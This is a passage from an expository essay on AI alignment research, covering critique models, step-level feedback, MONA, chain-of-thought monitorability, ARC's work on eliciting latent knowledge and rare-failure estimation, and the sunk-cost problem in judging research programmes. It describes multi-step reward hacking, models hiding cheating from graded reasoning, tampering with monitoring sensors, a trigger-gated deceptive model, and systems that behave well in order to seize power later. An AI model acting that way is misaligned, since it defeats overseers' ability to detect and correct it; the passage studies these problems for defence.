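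People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. For another test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries with a planned flaw, and readers with critiques found it 50% more often. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, even though their mistakes were harder to find.

Saunders and colleagues then compared a model's ability to recognise that an answer is flawed with its ability to explain why. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew. Larger models probably still recognised flaws that they didn't explain, and those are the flaws an overseer most needs to hear about. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained for debate had a similar weakness.

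Critiques have a use apart from safety, because large models could improve their own summaries by following them. This use gives developers a reason to train good critics even if no person reads the critiques, but little reason to close the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, since a model can often fix a flaw without explaining it.

Critiques also seem to need very little recursion, judging by Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments. In practice, one answer and one critic have replaced the tree of 111,111 people.

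### Feedback on steps or on outcomes

Ought eventually summarized the general idea as "supervise process, not outcomes". Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system in whatever way improves its results, while supervising process means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Ought (2022) gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

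Ought preferred process for two reasons. Results are often unavailable, as when somebody wants to know what a policy will do over 30 years, and a capable system trained on a measure of results may learn to corrupt the measure. Ought also explained why developers might abandon process anyway. They can start with a system whose parts each do something understandable, then tune all the parts together to raise one score. The score nearly always improves, but the parts gradually lose their understandable functions. This had already happened in vision and language research.

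Mathematics allows a fair comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, because researchers can grade both. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school math word problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among correct answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

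Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a larger benefit in 2023 on competition problems. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 solution steps that people had labelled as right or wrong. From many attempted solutions to each problem, this model picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that developers give up nothing by adopting a safer method that also works better.

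That argument holds only while the method outperforms the alternatives. When DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it said it had mainly rewarded final answers. It had tried reward models for steps and abandoned them, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because the model being trained learns to exploit the reward models. Ought had predicted roughly this. Feedback on steps spread because it raised mathematics scores, and developers who found a method that raised them further had no performance reason to keep it. The safety reason for keeping it is strongest on tasks where nobody can check the final answer, and mathematics benchmarks don't test those.

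### Keeping later rewards out of earlier steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turned the rule that Wu and colleagues had used for summaries into a safety method. The method addresses multi-step reward hacking, where an early action looks harmless but sets up a later trick.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training chooses the first action to maximize the total:

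reward now + reward at later steps.

MONA leaves out the later rewards. An overseer looks at the tests, estimates how useful they will be, and includes this estimate in the immediate reward. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's approval | Average later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Trivially easy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

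Ordinary training favours the easy tests because the program will always pass them, whereas MONA favours the thorough ones because only the overseer's approval counts at that step. Both methods use the same information, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no special value in easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on test-driven programming, a loan-application task in which a model could pass hidden information from one step to the next, and a small grid world in which an agent could interfere with the sensor monitoring it. Ordinary training produced multi-step reward hacking in all three, and MONA largely avoided it.

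MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the overseer. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance, so an excellent first step that looks pointless would earn no reward. Developers would therefore adopt MONA mainly for safety. In the summarising project, the same rule had almost no downside, because people could judge a chapter summary without knowing what happened to it later.

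MONA keeps one part of iterated amplification, Christiano's concern about where optimization happens. It doesn't need a tree, imitation or the claim that good parts make a good whole. An agent that gets no credit for later results has no training incentive to secretly set them up. This holds even if the agent is more capable than its overseer, as long as the overseer can still judge the current step.

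### Should developers grade a model's reasoning?

Current models usually write out a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer. It looks ideal for feedback on steps, but developers also read it for signs of misbehaviour, and grading it can make it unreliable for that purpose. If a grader marks down any reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning cheating but continue to do it. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that models under strong pressure of this kind went on cheating at programming tasks while hiding their intentions.

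OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at current scales didn't seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A small model that thinks for a long time can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

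OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning during part of the training of recent models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. That is reassuring about limited, accidental grading, but it is little evidence of what deliberate and sustained grading would do.

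Developers who follow Ought's 2022 advice should therefore grade only the intermediate work that a model hands over, such as a test suite, a plan or a chapter summary, and not its private reasoning. The book summaries and MONA both use intermediate work of this kind. A model could still hand over a respectable plan while planning something else in its reasoning, and the ungraded chain of thought may be the only place where an overseer could notice. That chain of thought is also the closest thing developers have to the view into a model's thinking that Christiano's informed oversight required.

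## One problem restated several times: from amplification's limits to mechanistic estimation

Iterated amplification can only teach a model what a person and some copies of the model can work out in steps. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) asked what to do about everything else a trained model has learned. Researchers at ARC, which he founded the following year, have restated the question several times since. Their current version is a conjecture about estimating the average output of a neural network.

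### Knowledge that nobody can check

In Christiano's terms, a fact is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that predicts the checkable facts happens to report it. People can check what Alice says next, but not what she is thinking. Nor can they directly check who controls a bank account, though they can read its statements. A model may need to represent Alice's thoughts in detail to predict her words, and still have no part that puts those thoughts into words.

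Christiano gave this example of how amplification could fail. Suppose training searches through an enormous number of models of physics and keeps one that predicts videos well. That model can also predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are worth money. The only reason to trust the model is that it predicted videos better than the others in the search. The search was far larger than anything the finished system could repeat or remember, so nobody can break it into parts for assistants to check. People who refuse to use the model fall behind those who do, but people who use it to choose plans may pick one in which computers off screen hack the cameras, and amplification gives them no way to find out.

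Christiano thinks people can't do without such facts. A company run entirely on quick, measurable tests would end up with code nobody could maintain and customers who no longer trusted it.

Training a model to report inaccessible facts is also difficult, because it may learn to give the reply that would most please its trainers. This bad policy later appeared as the human simulator in ARC's vault example.

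Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to develop. He no longer hoped it could extract all of a model's knowledge, but he still wanted a competitive system whose plans people could judge. A more pessimistic reader expected any method of extracting this knowledge to reduce performance or create a new weakness, because safety and performance might conflict.

### Searching for models that people understand

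Imitative generalization tries to avoid the problem with a search like the one in the SmartVault rounds for the picture of the world that would most improve people's predictions. It looks for a description of the world, z, that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. A simple version picks the z with the highest score on

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible the person finds the description. The sum measures how well the person predicts each outcome yᵢ from the situation xᵢ after reading the description. If the search works, people get the model's knowledge in a form they can use, and can work out for themselves whether someone has hacked a camera.

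Christiano's counterexample was a description written entirely in terms of atoms. Suppose it predicts every pixel, because the recorded video is easy to read off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Adding a sentence that says which atoms make up the diamond would help people notice a theft, but it wouldn't improve the prediction of any pixel. If the added sentence makes the description 1,000 times less plausible, the score falls by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 with no gain in prediction to offset the loss, so the search leaves the sentence out.

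This story turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself, but a small change fixed the counterexample. The model can reason approximately about some things, as any real model must, and still use concepts that are simpler or stranger than ours. This version involves no contradiction, and the sentence about the diamond still adds nothing useful.

The most useful thing ARC kept from imitative generalization was therefore the objection to it, the case of a model whose concepts don't match human ones. ARC dropped the assumption that searching for an understandable model would solve this case. Around this time, in 2021, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could describe a plausible failure.

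### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues published the question as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), without favouring a method for solving it. They also narrowed it from Alice's private thoughts, which are hard to define, to whether a camera shows what is really happening in a room, which is an objective fact that people understand perfectly well. An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody could understand how the camera had been tampered with. They acknowledged that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous decade, and claimed mainly to have stated this one more precisely.

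Amplification and debate were now only possible sources of help, and anyone could work on the problem by other means, as the prize entrants did. The problem was still directly linked to the original aim, since a solution would let people use a powerful predictor without having to trust what its cameras show.

In the report, ARC was optimistic about making "significant progress" "within a year (by end of 2022)", either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. By the end of 2022, nobody had solved ELK or shown it to be impossible. The prize had tested ARC's counterexamples against nearly 200 proposals, which was arguably some progress towards understanding the difficulty, although most of the counterexamples were already in the report. ARC responded mainly by changing its approach again.

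### Arguments that stop short of proof

The new approach began with a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Mathematicians often make good estimates of things they can't prove. For example, how often are n and n + 2 both prime, for n near a million? About one number in 13.8 is prime there, so if the two events were independent, both would happen with probability

(1/13.8)² ≈ 0.0052,

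or about 5.2 times in 1,000. Someone then points out that if n is prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that n + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to about 10.5 in 1,000. Somebody else considers division by 3. Given that n is prime, n + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two thirds for an ordinary number, so the estimate falls to 7.9. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about 6.9, which agrees well with actual counts.

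Each of these steps is a heuristic argument, in which we presume that events are independent and revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection. ARC wanted a formal procedure that would take a quantity and a list of such arguments and return an estimate that spurious arguments couldn't distort. It called finding this procedure an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example to explain the connection. Suppose a model predicts that camera A will show the diamond in half of the training cases, and that camera B will in half. If these predictions were independent, the model would predict the diamond on both cameras in a quarter of cases. But they always agree, so it does so in half. A good explanation of the model would account for the difference, and if nobody tampered with the cameras in training, that explanation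 would involve something inside the model that tracks the diamond. If the model later predicts a diamond on both cameras for some other reason, a detector can raise an alarm.

This version dropped the reporter. The detector doesn't have to translate the model's concepts into human ones or answer questions, so training can't produce a human simulator by mistake. The explanation can be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because only another program has to use it. ARC kept the vault and the aim of detecting tampering, but an alarm would show only that the reason for an output was unusual, not that anything was wrong.

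Christiano's plan at this stage had three parts: formalizing heuristic arguments, finding sufficiently specific explanations of a model's behavior, and checking whether a particular output happened for the reason given in the explanation. He expected significant progress on the first and third within six months, and saw finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

### False alarms in the vault

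David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in training, so a detector might mistake it for tampering. His former colleagues agreed that such false alarms could happen but expected them only in outlandish cases, whereas Matolcsi feared that a slightly unusual drill might trigger one.

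ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering looking odd. If we delete half the actions of a system that honestly guards the diamond, the robber may get it, but the cameras will still agree. If the system instead fakes the video, deleting half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty room. Matolcsi thought this clever but gave two cases it doesn't handle. The system might hire people to do the tampering, in which case deleting the instruction to hire them removes all the tampering at once. Or the robber might tamper with the cameras while an honest system defends them, in which case deleting half the system's defences would make it look guilty.

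He also doubted that the method would catch a system that behaves well in training in order to seize power later. When such a system later acts against people, it does so for the same reason it behaved well, which is to gain power.

These examples don't prove that no detector could work. Matolcsi thought the bigger problem was that nobody had anything close to an algorithm to test on them.

### Failures too rare to sample

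ARC had a second use for heuristic arguments, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines as estimating

P(C(M(x)) = 1).

Here x is a random input, M is the model, and C is a program that returns 1 if an output has some property, such as being catastrophic. If developers can check only 10,000 inputs and find no catastrophe, they can't tell whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

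ARC's 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability without ever having seen a catastrophe.

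Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only when a message is untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 messages. Multiplying these probabilities gives eight in a trillion, but Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, objects that the properties may be correlated in the world, whatever happens inside the model. People who write unkind messages may well write untrue ones too. ARC's usual answer was that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself knows about such correlations. Matolcsi could never work out exactly what this meant. If it meant extracting a probability that the model uses when it plans, he thought this led back to the problem of ELK.

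A hostile model could also misbehave only when given a signal that nobody can produce in testing. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. Until someone finds the factors, even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehavior would be astronomically low, so training against the estimate would do little to remove the behavior.

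The early results were modest. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that methods based on a model's internal workings beat naive sampling. But Matolcsi notes that ARC's method based on the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling, an established technique that picks inputs likely to cause the rare event.

### The matching sampling principle

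Until 2025, ARC had no agreed standard for how good an estimate based on structure had to be. It now has the matching sampling principle, under which such an estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* calls this a conjecture.

In more detail, the principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's weights there is a short explanation, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator:

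1. takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs
2. has an average squared error of at most ε² × V, where V is the variance of the network's output
3. is "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure.

Sampling 1/ε² inputs also gives an expected squared error of ε² × V. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, V is 0.25. Both methods may then use as much computation as 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

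The first version of the principle had a trivial solution, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error and variance in the second condition are averages over c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, and an explanation about as long as the network's weights is too short to contain all the answers.

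ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1. A mechanistic one should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to assume that the other inputs resemble the ones it checked. That assumption fails for a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

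An explanation is useless if nobody can find it. A stronger version of the principle is therefore that a second program can build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the total computation. One reason ARC wants to watch training is that the finished weights alone might be as hard to understand as a scrambled program. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input.

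### An estimator for random networks

In May 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC showed in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that they could beat sampling for one kind of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, here one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

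One unit is enough to show the idea. Suppose its two inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. The sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. After negative values become zero, the average output is

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Finding this doesn't require running the unit. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normal, so the method also passes further statistics, called cumulants, from layer to layer. These describe spread, correlation and more complicated departures from the normal distribution.

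For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². With 256 units in each of four hidden layers, the new method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With about as much computation as sampling N inputs, it sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30% of the true value when that probability was 100 times smaller than 1/N.

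The result covers only wide, untrained networks with random weights. The theoretical advantage shrinks with depth, and the current code is often slower in practice because nobody has optimized it for the hardware. Training changes which statistics matter, so the method would need an explanation of which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds estimators that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, but these also involve randomly chosen instances.

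Cumulant propagation comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments. ARC discovered the details that made it accurate only after deciding to compete with sampling, so this restatement clearly helped. It also moved the work much further from the original question. Someone can now contribute by estimating the permanent of a random matrix, a number calculated from its entries, without knowing anything about cameras or diamonds.

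### How the estimators are meant to help

In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher speaking only for himself sets out the current plan. A program would watch a model's training and record the structure it acquires. An estimator would use that record to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the probability was acceptably small. His account of the parts is frank:

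| Part of the plan | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | Work for wide MLPs |
| Finding the structure that training adds | No non-trivial problem fully understood |
| Real data instead of random inputs | Little concrete work so far |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
| Detecting anomalous reasons | Optional, and mostly on the back burner |

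The last row is the part of the plan that comes most directly from ELK. The researcher says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano's hope for progress within six months was badly mistaken, at least about checking reasons.

The original question also remains for the catastrophe detector, C. If the model is smarter than C, it may produce a catastrophic output that C rates as safe, just as a plan could produce a reassuring video. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this problem and mostly sets it aside, though ARC believes its agenda can address it too. An efficient estimator of how often C reports a catastrophe would be valuable if C were reliable, but it wouldn't by itself reveal the catastrophes C misses.

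### The dispute over what needs explaining

The broadest criticism in Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, concerns facts that a model picks up from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote that, and nothing inside the network explains it further. But if an explanation may treat such regularities as given, it might also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, and so miss deception.

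Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the program toward the right facts. He reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. He also admitted that he had never managed to describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best, so some of his objections may not apply to the plan they had in mind.

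A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. In 2025, ARC might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. ARC should therefore be able to estimate how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a particular opponent more accurately than by playing the games. ARC also no longer has to choose which details matter for the explanation. The explanation describes the structure the model has learned, and the estimator uses its own computing time on details that have no structure.

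For data, the reply proposes preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it. This is a sensible answer to Matolcsi's example, but ARC hasn't tested it. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question.

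The reply accepts that the new plan is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps, but denies that this merely hides the difficulty. ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a purely computational system by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives a nearer-term test, which is to find simple models of computation where researchers fully understand how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. It says continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag".

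## Telling progress from sunk-cost rescue

Researchers who restate a problem several times, as those at ARC have, may be getting closer to an answer. They may also be unwilling to give up years of work. It is hard to tell from outside, and the researchers may not know themselves.

### Sunk cost and escalation

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. In 1981 an American senator defended a canal project by saying that ending it after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

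Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the sunk-cost effect on people buying season tickets at a university theatre. They randomly charged buyers the full $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. They all held the same tickets by then, so the price should have made no difference. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, and their ticket use no longer differed significantly over the last five plays.

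A questionnaire produced a much larger effect. Students imagined running a company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect, when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish the plane. In a version where the company hadn't started, only 10 of 60 would have spent its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Part of the difference may come from a liking for finishing things. But when Arkes and Blumer asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially, the average estimate was 41% among those whose company had already invested and 34% among the rest. A research team may likewise overrate its own project without meaning to mislead anyone. Students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the effect.

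Escalation of commitment means persisting with a choice that is going badly, or investing more in it. Staw studied it with 240 business students in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Some of them chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million for research. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%. The effect was weaker when somebody else had made the first choice.

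Several later experiments have failed to reproduce this result. Armstrong and colleagues changed the decision to one about advertising or product design and found little sign of escalation among 365 people. They also pointed out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to work out the best investment, so either division could have been a reasonable choice. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used Staw's materials in Polish and found no escalation (*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, 2021).

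*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) tested 400 people and reproduced half of Staw's result. People gave more money to a division that had done well, the opposite of what he found. But as in Staw's study, those who had made the first choice themselves were more committed to it. After bad results, they gave their division $8.41 million on average, compared with $6.99 million from people who had inherited the choice.

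Researchers mostly invest effort, so the experiment in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) is more relevant to them. People did a task to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. The ordinary tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of this.

People sometimes stick with a project because of what they have already put into it, but a critic can't assume this about a particular research team. Even a biased team may have a good idea, so the critic still has to look at the work.

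### When past effort counts

Suppose a team has already spent S. It can continue at a further cost c, with probability p of achieving something worth V, or switch to an alternative with cost d, probability q and value W. It should continue if

pV − c − S > qW − d − S.

The sunk cost S appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, but the work already done can still change the other terms. A team that has built the software and learned how to train debaters can run the next debate experiment with fewer resources than a newcomer. This is a legitimate reason to continue unless the software and skills would help just as much with the alternative.

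Past work also provides evidence about p, and years without success usually lower it. Suppose there is an even chance that an approach can work at all, and if it can, the team has a 40% chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance of success in the first year is therefore 20%. After three years without success, the probability that the approach can work has fallen to

(0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³) ≈ 0.18,

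and the chance of success in the fourth year is only about 7%. If experience has halved the team's costs, the money that once paid for one year now pays for two, with a combined chance of success of about 11%. The team has become twice as efficient, but its project is still a worse investment than it was at the start.

### Neptune and Vulcan

After writing a dialogue about a single proof concerning polyhedra, Lakatos proposed a test for whole research programmes. A programme's supporters keep its central claims and change other assumptions when something goes wrong. A change is progressive if it leads to new predictions and observations later confirm at least some of them. A programme is degenerating if its changes only account for what people already knew.

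The prediction of Neptune passed this test. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unknown planet to explain the motion of Uranus, but his proposal also let him calculate where the planet would have to be. He wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found the planet within one degree of the predicted position on the night he received the letter.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun about 38 arcseconds (38/3,600 of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory could explain. He again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer then claimed to have seen a dark spot crossing the Sun, and Le Verrier used the report to calculate an orbit for the proposed planet, Vulcan. Astronomers watched for further crossings and searched near the Sun during eclipses,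 but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915 general relativity explained Mercury's motion without it.

Vulcan was a reasonable idea when Le Verrier proposed it. He had predicted Neptune by the same kind of reasoning, and in both cases astronomers knew where to look. They could tell which rescue had worked only by observing. Supporters could still have said that Vulcan was too small to see, but this would have given astronomers nothing new to find.

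In alignment, the new prediction can be about an experiment. For example, Elasky and colleagues' explanation of when debate helps a judge fits the five pairings of models they studied. It would be progressive in Lakatos's sense if somebody used it to correctly predict which new pairings debate would help. ARC's decision to compete with sampling has already led to a better estimator for random networks, which is progress in estimation but not yet in detecting tampered cameras.

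### The missing deadline

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time.

One of Lakatos's own examples shows how long a recovery can take. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, which would make their weights whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and better measurements didn't change this. About a century later, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture. Roughly three quarters of its atoms have a weight of 35 and the rest 37, so the average is

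0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

A deadline of even 80 years would have ended work on an idea that was largely right.

Lakatos replied that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing and how risky it is to continue. But journals may refuse to publish their work, and funders to pay for it. Feyerabend answered that a standard that lets researchers do whatever they like gives them no guidance.

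He was right about individual researchers. But a funder who can afford only three projects out of ten has to choose, and an honest record of successful and failed predictions would help. Waiting is also riskier in alignment than it was in chemistry, because a method that arrives long after the systems it was meant for may be useless.

### Choosing the working parts afterwards

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford objected to a common defense of scientific realism, and his objection applies directly to salvaging proposals. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true. When a successful theory turns out to be wrong, they often say that the parts responsible for its success have survived. For example, nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a substance called the ether. Later physicists dropped the ether but kept many of the equations,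 so a realist can say that the equations were responsible for the theory's success.

Stanford replied that realists use today's theories both to decide which parts of the old theory were true and to decide which parts made it successful, so the two answers are bound to match. At the time, James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the theory of electromagnetic waves, thought the ether was indispensable because he couldn't see how energy could cross empty space without something to carry it.

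The same thing can happen with a failed alignment proposal. It is easy to say now that the valuable part of impact measures was their connection with power, because Turner went on to study it. If he had proved important theorems about baselines instead, people might now say that baselines were the valuable part.

Naming the core in advance answers Stanford's objection. Barnes and Christiano did this in 2020 when they wrote down what a solution to obfuscated arguments would have to achieve. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025, readers could compare it with that description and see that it solved only part of the problem. Naming a core in advance doesn't make it true, since Maxwell would have named the ether. But his mistake would then have been clear, and nobody could have claimed afterwards that the ether was never important.

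### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has to decide whether a salvaged core deserves more work can ask:

- Did somebody name the core before the result that supports it?
- Does it yield anything that the original proposal did not?
- Has the difficulty moved to another component?
- Would someone with no stake in it start on it today?
- Does it still serve the original aim?

A dated document is enough to show that somebody named the core beforehand. If none exists, the reviewer can ask the team to write one now, then judge the next result against it.

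The core doesn't have to yield a working system. Designers can learn from the work on prover-estimator debate to support a conclusion with overlapping evidence instead of a long chain of necessary steps, which they couldn't have learned from the 2018 proposal. A new name for the same scheme, or a theorem that assumes away the only known counterexample, would give them nothing to use.

The newcomer in the question about stakes should have the team's tools and know its record, because both affect whether the work is worthwhile. But the newcomer has no reputation to protect. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* similarly recommends that researchers notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding.

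An organisation can also give the decision to someone who didn't start the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a real organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. In alignment research, a suitable person is hard to find, because outsiders may not understand the work and experts often have rival projects. Former team members, such as David Matolcsi at ARC, know the work well, although people who leave a project may want to believe they were right to leave.

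The valuable part of a proposal may no longer serve the original aim. Turner's theorems about power grew out of a search for a penalty on side effects, but they don't provide one, and he later warned that they don't show what trained systems will do. Estimating the permanent of a random matrix is a respectable problem, but anyone funding ARC to detect tampering should ask which steps connect the problem to that goal. Researchers can change their aim as long as they tell the people who supported the old one.

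### Shell games and missing hard parts

In a shell game, a swindler hides a pea under one of three shells and moves them around until the player loses track of it. Here is an example of what Benson-Tilsen seems to mean by the term in alignment. Suppose a designer says that a system is safe because an overseer checks its plans. The designer adds that the overseer can understand the plans because an AI assistant explains them, and that the assistant is honest because the overseer rewarded honest explanations in training. Each claim sounds reasonable on its own. But to reward honest explanations, the overseer had to recognise them, which requires already understanding the plans.

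To check whether a revised proposal solves the original difficulty, a reviewer can write down that difficulty, ask which component deals with it, and list what each component needs from the others. If every component relies on another to overcome the difficulty, the proposal hasn't solved it.

Soares did something like this in his 2022 survey of alignment plans, looking for the difficulty of a sudden jump in capabilities without a matching improvement in alignment. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system working towards even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is harder to define than diamond, so the plan assumes a solution to a harder version of the problem.

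He had a similar objection to using a second AI system to report what the first one knows. If the first suddenly becomes much more capable, the second may no longer understand its concepts. If the second becomes more capable at the same time, people need some way to keep it honest, so they again depend on the plan for truthful AI.

Soares recognized that some plans avoid the problem deliberately rather than through confusion. He described Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services as an attempt to get around the problem. Such a plan doesn't hide the difficulty if its designer is open about avoiding it, although Soares expected that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that contained the whole problem. He welcomed John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions because it would address the problem if it succeeded, though he doubted that it would. Reviewers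 should judge separately whether a plan would help if it succeeded and whether it is likely to succeed, because a plan that is likely to succeed may still not help.

Soares warned that he was arguing with imaginary versions of these researchers and had probably misunderstood some of their plans. His criticisms also depend on the sudden change he expects. A reviewer who expects capabilities and alignment to improve together can still use his method but should look for a different difficulty.

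### Deciding in advance when to stop

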